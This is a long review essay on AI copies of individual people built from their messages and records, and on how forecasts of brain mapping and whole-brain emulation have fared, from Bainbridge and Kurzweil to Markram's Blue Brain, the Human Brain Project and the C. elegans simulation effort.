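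*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Judges saw several replies to the same question, one by the volunteer and the rest by different copies, and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. Five strangers, given only a short profile of the volunteer, ranked one copy above the real person. Seven friends, who had known the volunteer for at least three years, ranked the real replies first. The study deliberately excluded close relatives, who would presumably have been even harder to fool.

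In that study, fine-tuned copies reproduced the volunteer's casual tone, while copies that retrieved old messages did better on opinions and preferences. Copies that combined both methods did best.

The longest conversations are in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), which tested a copy of the lead author built from 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. Twenty friends who had known him for between 2 and 13 years chatted for up to ten minutes with two unnamed partners and had to say which was really him. They picked the copy over another friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds, and the author himself over the copy in 13 of 20.

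A perfect copy would be chosen about half the time against the original. This one was chosen 35% of the time, but with only 20 rounds the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 57%. When groups of three friends played the game without any AI, they identified the right person in 17 rounds out of 30, hardly better than tossing a coin. So a copy may pass this test only because ten minutes of typed chat contains few clues to identity.

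The friends who spotted the copy noticed too many emojis, repeated phrases and a reluctance to argue. One said the real author would have pushed back when called incompetent. The copy ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the other two studies used small open models. All of these are well behind today's models, so current systems might avoid some of these mistakes.

### Private memories

Shi and colleagues designed IMPersona to test personal knowledge as well as writing style, but the 44% figure covers the whole impersonation, so it doesn't show how much the copies knew about the person. Wellyanto and colleagues tried to keep private memories out of their game, because a question about last year's birthday present would have ended it at once. They gave players a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and disqualified anyone who asked personal questions. That rule made for better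 conversations, but it removed the kind of question that best separates a behavioural copy from an emulation.

A shared memory still slipped through when the real author mentioned New Orleans, where he and a friend had been to a bachelor party, and the friend recognised him by it. The copy saw the same exchange but didn't respond to it. Wellyanto and colleagues found that the copy seldom invented facts but also rarely used the biographical details it had, even when they were relevant. Better retrieval could not supply memories that had left no record, such as those of the diarist's childhood.

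### New situations and the passage of years

The 19 new studies come closest to testing copies in unfamiliar situations, though an unusual survey question is only mildly unfamiliar. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) goes further by asking copies to judge a conversation partner they have never met. It withholds the real first calls of 355 pairs of people from the copies, so that researchers can compare each copy's verdict with the person's. None of these studies compared a copy with its original during a bereavement, a new job or a serious illness.

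People's answers change over time, which affects how a copy's accuracy is measured as well as how accurate it is. Few attitudes change in two weeks, the gap used in Park's study. On 108 of 131 survey questions, its participants were more consistent over that gap than earlier researchers had found people to be in interviews two years apart. Normalised accuracy divides a copy's accuracy by the person's own consistency, so a longer gap can raise the score even if the copy matches no more answers. If a copy matches 65% of someone's answers, its normalised accuracy is 81% when the person's consistency is 80%, and 93% when it is 70%.

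The Dutch study did test whether copies could predict later answers, but only a year or two ahead. Guo and colleagues instead varied how many years of past messages the copy could draw on. Its replies resembled the volunteer's more closely as the history grew to about eight years, then slightly less with longer histories, perhaps because the volunteer had changed since writing the oldest messages.

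Researchers could test a copy's accuracy over decades without collecting new data. Households in the German panel have been answering questions for 41 years, and Kinzinger and Hartmann used only the answers from 2023. Researchers could build a copy of someone from their answers in the 1990s and ask it the questions that the same person answered thirty years later.

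## Predictions for personality copies and models trained on brain recordings

A few writers predicted that a person could be rebuilt from records of their life long before language models could imitate anyone. This has partly come true, since software now fluently reproduces people's style and stated views. But nobody has shown that a copy can recover a memory the person never recorded, or that it would be the same person. Researchers disagree about whether more data would help. Some propose "lo-fi" emulation, which trains a model on both behaviour and partial brain recordings.

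### Bainbridge and personality capture

The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge described two routes for transferring a person in a 2006 lecture. The "neuro-structural" route would map the connections between neurons. Bainbridge (2006) expected this to take several decades and suspected it would transfer nobody until fully mature, because one connection might mean nothing without a model of all the others. The "behavioural" route would record a person's words, actions and physiological reactions. He predicted that behavioural copies would gradually become more faithful "over the coming years", but gave no date.

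Bainbridge also thought that recording people was already easier than emulating them, so researchers could record those who were about to die and work out how to reanimate them later. He proposed a centre where people would spend several days taking tests, including a 500-item questionnaire and a 2,000-item one with questions about the year 2100. Participants would then answer more questions at home for months and return for annual check-ups. He suggested improving the copies through repeated rounds of capturing one aspect of a personality, emulating it, checking how well it matched, and refining it. This implies a modest test, in which a copy is judged one aspect at a time.

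In his later work, he mostly collected data. *Whole-Personality Emulation* (Bainbridge, 2012) reported questionnaire answers from 3,267 Americans, gathered by phone. *Consciousness and Culture* (Bainbridge, 2023) gave the eventual total as 5,081. Each person rated 100 traits twice, once for how good the trait is and once for how well it described them. When he set a statistical program to find five underlying dimensions, it found roughly the "Big Five" that psychologists use, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. With a looser rule, it found 15. He concluded that the Big Five are only a starting point for describing an individual, and wrote that progress in the field had been difficult.

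His forecast of gradual improvement was right, but it was so vague that almost any progress would have confirmed it. Most of the improvement came from language models trained on the writing of millions of other people, and little came from longer questionnaires. His advice to record first and emulate later has held up better. A language model given someone's diaries and interviews from 2006 could imitate that person much better than any program of that time.

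### Rothblatt's mindfiles

Martine Rothblatt, who leads the Terasem Movement, calls the collected digital records of a person a "mindfile". In 2012 she announced an experiment to test whether software could turn a mindfile into something with that person's consciousness. Psychologists would assess the person from their recorded interactions, then interview software that draws on the same recordings, and compare the two. Bainbridge quotes her calling the experiment a "multi-decade test", so no result is due yet.

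That comparison is seriously flawed because the psychologists would judge the software against the mindfile it was built from, so a program that repeated the mindfile convincingly would do well. They would learn how closely the software matched those records, but very little about anything the records left out. They also have no agreed way to detect consciousness in an interview.

Terasem's early product, LifeNaut, created avatars that could hold only a simple conversation, according to Futurismic's summary of a *New Scientist* article. To make one, a user rated some 480 statements, such as "I like to please others", and then uploaded diary entries and photographs tagged with names and dates. A current language model could do far more with the same material.

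### Kurzweil's father

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting when technologies will arrive, told ABC News in 2011 that he hoped to build an avatar so realistic that talking to it would be like talking to his father. His father Fredric, a musician, died in 1970, and Kurzweil has kept boxes of his letters, music and other papers. Kurzweil's goal implies a test in which someone who knew the original talks to the copy and judges the likeness. He gave no date for the avatar, and the nearest he came was his long-standing prediction that a computer will pass for human in conversation by 2029.

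In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes a chatbot that answers questions with sentences his father wrote. The bot doesn't invent memories, but it can't report anything his father didn't write down. A language model trained on the same writings would talk more naturally but would probably make things up.

Other writers made similar proposals. Steinhart (2007) imagined a "digital ghost" made of a diary, meaning all the information recorded about a life, and an "animator", a program meant to reconstruct the person's first-person perspective from the diary. Ideally, the ghost could pass a Turing test personalised to the person it copies. Turchin's *Digital Immortality* relies on a future superintelligence, which it predicts will be able to simulate people from the past. It ranks this as plan C, after life extension and cryonics, and recommends making art as the best way to leave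 useful information about oneself.

### Copies on the market

Companies have been selling copies of people for years. Replika, a companion app, grew out of a chatbot that Eugenia Kuyda built from the messages of a friend who died in 2015. HereAfter AI interviewed customers and let their relatives later ask questions and hear the recorded answers. In 2020 a Canadian man used a website called Project December to chat with an imitation of his dead fiancée, which he had set up with a short description and a few of her messages. Delphi makes chatbots that imitate living experts and coaches, for their followers to consult.

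These products confirm the part of the predictions about imitation. In blind conversations, copies already fool some of the people who know the original. Catherine Liang, a doctoral student interviewed by the McGovern Institute, thinks a model might one day imitate someone's memories, personality and behaviour closely enough to count as a "digital descendant". That term fits better than "upload" because it doesn't imply that the original has survived.

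Better imitation may never settle whether a copy is the same person as the original. In *Transfer of personality to a synthetic human ('mind uploading')*, Bamford and Danaher point out that most people who debate this treat continued identity as an objective matter, and they explore how far it is socially constructed. A copy that the family treated as their father would have a stronger claim if identity depends largely on other people's acceptance, but not if it depends on the brain's own causal history. Unless the forecaster specifies which view applies, a forecast that a person will survive as a copy has no clear way to come true.

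### Sandberg's case that behaviour reveals too little

The question of unrecorded memories is easier to study, because it depends partly on how much information behaviour gives away. Sandberg (2012), in *How many persons can there be*, assumes a reconstructor with unlimited computing power, so that only a lack of data can stop it. He then counts the possible brains. A brain with $10^{11}$ neurons has about $0.5 \times 10^{22}$ pairs of neurons, and its $10^{15}$ synapses could join those pairs in an enormous number of ways. Picking out one arrangement takes

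$$\log_2 \binom{0.5 \times 10^{22}}{10^{15}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{16} \text{ bits.}$$

Many of these brains would belong to the same person by any ordinary standard. Sandberg assumes that a person would remain the same if a tenth of their brain's connections were rearranged, which lowers the requirement to about $2 \times 10^{16}$ bits.

He compares this with what people reveal. Twitching each of the body's 639 or so muscles ten times a second would convey a few kilobits a second. Speech conveys only a few bits a second by his estimate. If a person gave away 10 kilobits a second, the reconstructor would need

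$$\frac{2 \times 10^{16}}{10^{4}} = 2 \times 10^{12} \text{ seconds} \approx 63{,}000 \text{ years}$$

of observation. Even that is generous, because it counts only new and relevant information, and people repeat themselves constantly.

Recording what someone sees and hears doesn't solve the problem either, even though it would provide more than enough data. Sandberg puts the brain's sensory input at up to 200 megabits a second, or $5 \times 10^{17}$ bits over 80 years. Two programs given the same input can store different things, and babies already differ in personality. Reconstructing a person from the recording would therefore require knowing the state of the brain that received the input, which is what the reconstruction is meant to find out.

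The weakest step is the count of possible brains, which treats every wiring pattern as equally likely even though human brains grow under similar genetic instructions and learn about similar worlds. The assumption about a tenth of the connections matters much less. If half of them could change without altering the person, the requirement would only fall to about $10^{16}$ bits. Recording for 80 years at 10 kilobits a second could supply enough information only if Sandberg's number were about 800 times smaller, and only a better account of what human brains have in common could reduce it that much.

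### Gwern Branwen's case that people are compact

In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, the writer Gwern Branwen asks how many more bits someone would need to turn a model of an average human brain into a model of one person. If the number is small, scanning one brain in detail might be enough to capture what brains have in common, and cheaper records could supply what is particular to each other person. Branwen calls a person rebuilt from such records a "beta upload".

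One argument draws on a 1986 study by Thomas Landauer, who tested how quickly people take in and forget text and pictures. He estimated that a person gains about 1.4 billion bits over 70 years, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Normal speech carries about 39 bits a second, so 10,000 hours of it contain about as many bits as Landauer's estimate.

Branwen also argues that brains are redundant. Patients who lose a hemisphere to epilepsy surgery typically recover well, and engineers can often make a trained neural network much smaller without making it noticeably worse. AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any human, takes up about 300 megabytes. If a brain needs a petabyte and stores Go as efficiently as AlphaGo Zero does, a champion's knowledge of the game would occupy less than 0.00003% of that petabyte.

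Evidence also suggests that a few facts about a person predict many others. In twin studies, genes account for about half the variation in the average trait, and the genetic differences between one person and a reference genome might fit into a few megabytes. Stillwell, whose team gathered questionnaires from 6 million Facebook users, says that software using digital records predicts people's psychology as accurately as their spouses do.

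The table gives both sides' numbers. *If we’re relying on a future superintelligence to reconstruct our brains* argues against relying on a lifetime's recordings, but it quotes the passage that gives the figure for them.

| Quantity | Bits | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five scores, to the nearest 1% | 33 | Sandberg |
| One person's genetic differences from a baseline | $1.6 \times 10^{8}$ | Sandberg |
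| Memory gained over 70 years | $1.4 \times 10^{9}$ | Landauer, cited by Branwen |
| Typing at full speed for every waking minute of a life | About $2 \times 10^{10}$ | Branwen's 2.8 billion words, at 8 bits each |
| Behaviour over 80 years, at 10 kilobits a second | $2.5 \times 10^{13}$ | Sandberg's rate |
| Recordings of a lifetime | Under $2 \times 10^{14}$ | Quoted passage |
| Wiring that distinguishes one person | $2 \times 10^{16}$ | Sandberg |

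Landauer's number is 14 million times smaller than Sandberg's, and the figure for a lifetime of behaviour falls between them. The two estimates measure different things, though. Landauer estimated how much people can recall or recognise. Sandberg objected that Landauer's figure seems to cover consciously learned facts but omit the information embodied in who someone is, such as temperament or ways of making decisions.

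### Small is not the same as visible

Even if Branwen is right about size, a person's memories might not be recoverable. A ten-character password holds only about 65 bits, but a million hours of video of its owner wouldn't reveal it if the owner never typed or said it on camera. Similarly, a woman may clearly remember a conversation with her late husband that she never mentioned to anyone and that didn't affect anything she did afterwards. The memory would take very little space to store, but a reconstructor couldn't work out from her behaviour what was said.

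Branwen's partial answer is that a childhood memory someone can't easily recall may not matter much to who they are, and that if a forgotten event did matter, its effects should still be visible. For example, someone whose abusive parents left them unable to form relationships will visibly lack relationships, whether or not anyone recovers the memory of the abuse. This is reasonable for forgotten events, but it doesn't cover the widow's conversation, which she remembers well.

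Branwen also argues that a copy needn't reproduce the random part of people's answers, since a choice that varies from day to day for no reason reveals little about who they are. This is persuasive, and it's why researchers divide a copy's accuracy by the person's own consistency. But specific private memories aren't random, so the compact view is much weaker for them than for traits, opinions and habits. Even there, Branwen says that knowing someone's IQ and Big Five scores is "nowhere near enough" to continue their identity.

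### Observations that would favour each side

A useful test would be to give copies ever larger records and ask them questions unrelated to anything in those records. It would favour Branwen if accuracy kept rising until it matched people's own consistency, and Sandberg if accuracy levelled off well below that however much data the copies had. So far, giving copies more than 500 survey answers has added almost nothing to their accuracy on unfamiliar questions. This is only weak evidence against Branwen's compact view, because at a couple of bits per answer the whole record holds about a thousand bits, far less than either side thinks a person requires.

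The fifty questions about unrecorded but confirmable events would test private memories directly. If copies answered them much better than strangers with the same general knowledge, behaviour must reveal more than Sandberg thinks.

Researchers could run a cleaner experiment on animals. They could train some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid another, then film all of them doing unrelated things. Using only the films, they would adjust a copy of the same generic fly model to match each fly, then test which smell each copy avoids. If the copies avoided the same smells as their flies, that would suggest that behaviour can reveal a memory that isn't in use. A failure would be less informative unless the generic model was already good, because the copies might fail even if the films contained the necessary information.

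Researchers could also use wiring maps to test Sandberg's count. If two animals behaved alike and had learned the same things, but their brains shared far fewer than 90% of their comparable connections, much of what he counts would be irrelevant to the individual.

### Lo-fi emulation

Lo-fi emulation combines behavioural data with brain recordings to overcome the limits of behavioural data alone, without measuring every neuron. Mitelut, a neuroscientist at New York University and the University of Basel, calls it an "intriguing and possibly shorter-term goal" than recording all of an animal's neurons while it behaves naturally. He proposes training models on precise, long-running records of behaviour combined with neural data. He would use research on how brains make decisions to estimate the minimum set of neurons to record. He has begun with rodents, and his project at New York University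 records their natural behaviour for weeks at a time.

Mitelut would judge the result with a Turing test for agency, which checks whether the model reproduces the animal's natural behaviour accurately enough. This resembles the "embodied Turing test" that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, in which a virtual animal has to handle new environments as the real one would. A virtual beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. The embodied test doesn't check for mismatches inside the model, so passing it would show only that the model is a good simulation. By Zanichelli and colleagues' standard, a lo-fi model isn't even a minimal emulation unless it also uses an accurate connectome.

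A group at a workshop in Oxfordshire drew up a plan for mice, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). It has four steps:

1. Record extensive video and audio of a mouse throughout its life.
2. Use machine learning to infer an artificial neural network that would produce the same behaviour, with constraints on how the network can be wired.
3. Run the network as a virtual twin of the mouse.
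4. Scan the mouse's connectome to check whether the twin is functionally equivalent.

The main test would compare how a two-year-old mouse and its twin react to new tasks. It has to come before the final scan, which destroys the brain. The group hoped to succeed without fully understanding the neuroscience and estimated the cost at about $10 million. That budget looks low if it includes a complete connectome, since even the lowest published estimate for a first mouse map is higher. The scan alone also wouldn't prove that the twin is equivalent to the mouse, since the same wiring can behave in different ways. The project came sixth in the participants' vote, and only the top three received grants, of $1,000 to $3,000.

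### How much partial recordings could add

Sandberg's calculation gives a rough idea of how much brain recordings would help. He concluded that collecting enough data within a human lifetime would take tens of megabits a second and a direct connection to the nervous system. With 1,000 electrodes in a person's brain, each providing 200 bits a second, the total would be 0.2 megabits a second, cutting the 63,000 years to about 3,200. In mice, microscopes can already record about a million neurons at once, roughly twice a second, or about 2 million data points a second. But the sessions are short, and many of those data points repeat information from neighbouring neurons or the previous image.

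Lo-fi emulation of people therefore depends on Branwen being at least partly right. The recordings can't determine a whole brain, so most of the model has to come from what brains have in common. Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey made a similar proposal at the workshop. According to Foresight Institute's summary, he would start from a standard "blueprint" brain and adjust it to match an individual, using data such as EEG, which picks up brain activity through the scalp. EEG can't distinguish individual neurons, so it might capture someone's typical brain rhythms but is very unlikely to capture their memories.

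Recordings can capture influences between neurons that a wiring map misses. Barry Bentley told the workshop that in *C. elegans*, only about 1% of neuron pairs with correlated activity share a synapse. He took this as evidence of signalling outside synapses. The figure probably overstates the amount of such signalling, since two neurons can also be correlated because a third drives both or a chain of synapses links them. Still, a model trained on activity can learn these influences without anyone having to identify their cause.

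### Models of mouse visual cortex

The strongest results so far come from the mouse visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes vision. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a model trained on recordings from this area in mice watching films. It predicted how neurons would respond to new films and to kinds of image it hadn't been trained on, such as moving dots. It needed only a little data from each new mouse because it had already learned from other mice how the visual cortex tends to respond.

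That supports the idea of a shared model with small individual adjustments, at least for vision. Mice with normal eyesight would be expected to process moving edges in similar ways, whereas their memories of particular events depend on what happened to each of them. The model also predicted some anatomical features, including cell types, well from activity alone. Recordings of brain activity can therefore reveal some of the brain's structure, but still far less than an individual's full wiring.

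Ito and colleagues' 2026 model, described earlier, is more detailed because it fits wiring and cell types as well as recordings. Both models cover only one brain region and mostly predict reactions to what the mouse is seeing, while a lo-fi upload would have to decide what to do next and remember what happened last week.

### The few dates on offer

Mitelut's summary calls lo-fi emulation "possibly shorter-term" without saying how short, and the mouse project gives a cost but no date. At the workshop, Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, did discuss a timeline for a related approach: uploading a human brain within five years, or by 2028. He would scan every synapse and use transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to learn how brain structure produces function. As with lo-fi emulation, the hope is to replace neuroscience with machine learning, but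 this approach needs a complete high-resolution scan.

Foresight Institute reports that McIntyre thought the scan could be done within a year for less than $100 million. The most optimistic estimate for a human connectome is $1 billion, more than ten times as much. McIntyre also said researchers should experiment on simpler brains first. Nobody has finished mapping a mouse brain, and 2028 is about two years away, so a human upload by then looks very unlikely.

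## How earlier predictions about brain mapping and simulation turned out

Several forecasts like McIntyre's 2028 date for a human upload have already passed their dates. In 2009 a neuroscientist promised a working human brain in a computer within ten years, and in 2011 a researcher gave a 99.8% chance that someone would simulate a worm's nervous system by 2020. Neither happened in time. Forecasts about brain maps and the size of simulations have been closer, but so few forecasts of any kind have reached their dates that the difference could be luck.

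Below, a forecast counts as met only if the predicted event happened by the stated date. If it happened later, the forecast missed, and the delay is worth recording separately. Some forecasts are too vague to score because they have no date or no condition that anyone could check.

### Maps of small and large brains

MICrONS, the US project that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, is the clearest case of a forecast that held up. The government's intelligence research agency launched it in 2016 as a five-year programme, and the teams released their images and automatic tracing on schedule in 2021. People have proofread few of the traced axons, so the forecast was only mostly met if "mapping" includes proofreading.

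Mapping the fruit fly brain also took much longer than imaging it. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, describes how Zheng and colleagues imaged a whole fly brain in 7,050 slices at about seven minutes each, which comes to 34 days of continuous imaging. They published the images in 2018, but the proofread map of the female brain didn't come out until October 2024. A forecast for the fly connectome based on the microscope's speed would have been years too early, even though the microscope performed as expected.

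A brain-mapping forecast made this year may soon prove wrong. Schons expected one complete map of a larval zebrafish brain in 2026, but in September the best-known candidate was only a draft. Another team could still finish first, though only a few weeks of the year are left.

Forecasts about mapping human brains are harder to score. In a 2010 talk, Sebastian Seung said that finding a complete human connectome would take generations. That was cautious when others were promising a simulated brain within a decade, but he gave no date, so hardly anything that happens this century could contradict him. Kurzweil was far more specific in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he expected microscopic robots to scan living brains from the inside by the late 2020s. A few years remain, and no such device is close to working. Even the official plans for mapping mouse brains, from the Wellcome Trust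 and BRAIN CONNECTS, run into the 2030s.

### Modha's human-scale simulation

In November 2009 a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex has. In the accompanying notes, Modha (2009) predicted that "a near real-time human-scale simulation may become possible" in 2019 on a supercomputer running at 1 exaflop (a billion billion calculations a second) with 4 petabytes of memory.

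The requirement roughly follows from the cat run. That simulation was 4.5% of the size of a human cortex and ran 83 times slower than real time, on a machine capable of 0.5 petaflops. Scaling it up to full size and full speed gives

$$\frac{0.5}{0.045} \times 83 \approx 920 \text{ petaflops},$$

or about one exaflop. The same scaling turns the machine's 144 terabytes of memory into 3.2 petabytes. Modha then extended the trend in supercomputer speeds to see when such a machine would exist. The trend slowed, and the first supercomputer to pass an exaflop on the standard benchmark did so in 2022.

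Whether anyone has run a human-scale simulation depends on what counts as human scale. IBM passed the human brain's number of neurons early. In November 2012, *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reported a simulation of 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses that ran 1,542 times slower than real time. But the neurons were the simplified units of a planned IBM chip, and the team stated that it had not built a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain. Other groups simulated parts of the brain at full size. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), Japan's K computer ran a simulation of a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons in 2019.

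A Fudan University run seems to have been the first to model a whole human brain region by region. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) described it three years after Modha's date. The run had 86 billion neurons, four times as many as Modha's target implies, because he was thinking only of the cortex. But it had only 47.8 trillion synapses, about a quarter of the 200 trillion that his scaling implies. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reported a run on a Chinese supercomputer with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Wong and colleagues cite estimates of 60 to 240 trillion synapses for the human total, so that run may or may not have as many as a human brain.

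The other half of the prediction, near real-time speed, failed outright. The Fudan model took between 65 and 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, depending on how often its neurons fired. The cat-scale run of 2009 had taken 83 seconds to do the same. Over those 13 years, the builders used their extra computing power to make the models larger and gained no speed.

CerebroSim suggests that Modha's list of requirements was also incomplete. It ran on 18,432 nodes with a combined peak of about 2.2 exaflops and 10.6 petabytes of memory, more than double what he had asked for, but sustained only 24.44 petaflops, about 1% of that peak. Feng and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to communication. The average message carrying spikes between processors is 357 bytes, too short to use more than about 4% of a network link's capacity.

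### What the large simulations leave out

The 2009 announcement started a public fight about whether the size of a brain simulation matters. Henry Markram, who was building a much more detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer and accused Modha of "mass deception". Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reports that he also called the paper a hoax and a scam. But Modha had not claimed that the model could do what a cat does. He wrote in his notes that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and that neuroscientists did not know how to wire up a thinking system.

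The human-scale runs since then support Markram's complaint. Lu and colleagues compared their model with brain scans of one co-author. After the team tuned the model to his resting brain signals, the simulated and real signals had an average correlation of 0.93. When he rated pictures and the team gave the model activity for only the visual input region, the average across the brain fell to 0.53. The fits used a network of 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each. The 86-billion-neuron version took its parameters from the same fit, so running it showed that the computers could handle a network that large but added little evidence that the model resembled a brain.

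The model also omits the delays between neurons and the way synapses change with learning. CerebroSim goes further to save memory and can regenerate synapses by a fixed rule as needed, instead of storing every one. This works well when the wiring is a statistical guess anyway, but it rules out learning unless the program stores the changes somewhere else. The much-criticised cat-scale model of 2009 did have synapses that changed with activity.

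### Markram's ten years

Markram's own forecast is the most famous failure in the field. In July 2009 he told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that it was "not impossible to build a human brain" and that "we can do it in 10 years", according to *Artificial brain ’10 years away’*, a BBC News report by Fildes. He said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED to talk. Ten years later to the day, *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) reported that he "did not succeed".

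He was less confident in 2006, when Boston University's *Mind over matter* reported him saying that his Blue Brain Project "may not be completed in our lifetime". National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported that by 2013 he had been saying "within a decade" for years. A forecast that keeps moving like this can be tested only if someone recorded the original date.

Fortunately, he also published a chart. Markram (2012), an article in *Scientific American*, set out the steps:

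- 2005, a single neuron
- 2008, a column of rat cortex with 10,000 neurons
- 2011, a circuit of 100 such columns
- 2014, a complete rodent brain
- 2023, a complete human brain

The first three dates had already passed when the article appeared, so only the last two were forecasts, and neither was met. The rodent brain was due in two years. More than fourteen years later, the closest result is a simulated mouse cortex with 9 million biophysically detailed neurons, about an eighth of the number in a mouse brain. Feng and colleagues cite it as a milestone.

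Markram's plan was less absurd than it looks now, because it didn't depend on a connectome, a map of the brain's connections. Critics objected that nobody could measure all 100 trillion of them. Markram agreed, and said he would instead work out the rules by which a brain wires itself up and let a supercomputer apply them. With good enough rules, a generic emulation would not have needed the map, though an emulation of a particular person would have. Collins thinks this method is unlikely to reproduce even an insect's behaviour accurately, because it uses typical connections where the real ones are needed.

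Markram's computing forecast held up better. He expected exaflop machines around 2020 and was off by about two years. He also thought a petaflop machine was enough to simulate a rat brain at cellular detail, and such machines already existed when he wrote. A shortage of computers therefore doesn't explain why the rodent brain simulation was late.

### Three versions of the Human Brain Project's goal

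In 2013 Markram's proposal for the Human Brain Project won one of the European Union's two largest research grants, and the project ran for ten years. People still disagree about whether it failed, mainly because its goal was stated in different ways.

The October 2010 proposal for the Human Brain Project gave its main goal as to "pave the way to simulating the complete human brain". Almost any useful neuroscience could count as doing that, so the goal is too vague to score. The proposal also promised to "completely solve the technological challenges" of simulating the brain down to the level of molecules, which the project did not do. In public, Markram went further, saying the project would reconstruct and simulate the human brain at a cellular level within a decade.

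Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 article reprinted from *Nature*, judged the project by its publicly stated aim and found that it "did not achieve its goal of simulating the whole human brain". The project produced an atlas of about 200 brain regions, a model of one part of the hippocampus with 5 million neurons, and personalised brain models that surgeons are testing in a trial with 356 epilepsy patients. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told the magazine that he saw "bits of the brain".

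The official review for the European Commission is much more favourable. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's specific objective as a shared computing infrastructure for neuroscience, and by that standard the project succeeded. Its platform, EBRAINS, had 8,475 returning users when the project ended, and the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for how many institutions used the platform and contributed to it.

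Both verdicts are fair, because they concern different goals. In 2014 several hundred scientists signed an open letter criticising the project, and a mediation committee then told it to choose "concrete and achievable" objectives. It did, and met many of them. But anyone judging the original forecast has to use the original goal. Pipa's panel acknowledges further on that work linking the smallest scales of the brain to behaviour is still in an early phase, and that simulations of large-scale models at cellular detail are out of reach for most researchers.

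### The worm that was supposed to be easy

The roundworm *C. elegans* should have been the easy case, with only 302 neurons and a wiring diagram available since 1986. In 2011 David Dalrymple was starting a project at MIT called Nemaload. He argued that the wiring diagram was of little use without measurements from living worms, so he planned to stimulate single neurons with light thousands of times and record how the others responded. He expected to finish in two or three years.

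When asked for odds, Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by the start of 2020. He wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open by then. Asterisk quotes this remark and notes that the problem was still open in 2025. Dalrymple left the project in 2012. In April 2026, The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* proposed the worm as a test bed for "a first actual attempt" at a model of this kind.

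Dalrymple was clearer than most forecasters in this field, so it is easy to see where he went wrong. He gave failure a 0.2% chance, made up of 0.04% for an event that disrupted neuroscience or civilisation and 0.16% for the worm being so hard that it took more than eight years. A well-calibrated forecaster is wrong about once in every 500 forecasts made with 99.8% confidence. Dalrymple knew about the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, and said that knowing about it didn't make it go away. A reader suggested taking 10 to 15 points off any technological forecast, but his would still have been badly wrong at about 85% to 90%.

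Another reader gave 90% odds that nobody would emulate the worm by 2015, reasoning that first-year doctoral students are usually far too optimistic. This forecast, which almost nobody remembers, was correct.

Funding may explain the failure as much as biology does. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, a 2021 review on the forum LessWrong, first blamed the difficulty of the problem, but a later correction noted that Dalrymple had cited a lack of money. Dalrymple replied that work of this kind had been a poor choice for an academic career, at least until about 2018. A group led by Andrew Leifer eventually made the measurements he wanted. They stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded the responses of others, covering 10,438 pairs, and found that signals often did not spread as the anatomy predicted. Dalrymple was probably right about which data were needed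 to simulate the worm, but he expected them too soon.

Dalrymple's forecast would have been hard to judge if the result had been closer, because he declined to write down formal criteria, on the grounds that he would know success when he saw it. In 2014 the press reported that someone had put a worm's brain into a Lego robot, which turned round when it bumped into things. *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, a review from the same year, found that the builder seemed to have set every connection to +1 or −1 instead of measuring its strength. A generous judge might have called the robot a functional simulation, in which case Dalrymple's 76% forecast would have missed by only a few months.

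### Uploads by a fixed date

Dmitry Itskov, a Russian businessman, founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 with a timetable for four "avatars". The first, due between 2015 and 2020, was a robotic copy of the human body that a person would control by thought. This prediction partly came true, since people have steered robots and moved robotic arms with signals from their brains, but nobody has a robotic body good enough to substitute for their own. The second, due by 2025, was an artificial body into which surgeons would transplant a living brain. Nobody has done this or is close to doing it. The third, an artificial brain that receives a human personality, is due between 2030 and 2035, and the fourth, a body like a hologram, is due by 2045.

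Only the third avatar in Itskov's timetable resembles an emulation, and the timetable includes no way to check that the personality had been transferred. The first two steps would not bring the third much closer, because a brain that controls a robot or lives inside one is still biological, and keeping it alive doesn't require scanning or modelling it.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, largely from reverse-engineering the brain. Judged by behaviour alone, he was about right, because language models now do a great deal of what human intelligence does. But he seems to have meant models of the brain's own regions, and in that sense he was wrong. He also predicted uploading at the end of the 2030s, which is too far off to judge yet.

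Collins made a more modest forecast in 2018, arguing that emulating an insect "could be realistically achievable within the next 20 years", or by 2038. He needed a complete wiring map of a fly's brain and another that includes the nerve cord, and both now exist. Current fly models still fall short of his standard because they treat each neuron as a single point, while he asks for realistic electrical behaviour along its branches. Twelve years is a reasonable time to fix that. His wording also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because if no insect has been emulated by 2038, he could say that it was achievable but never funded.

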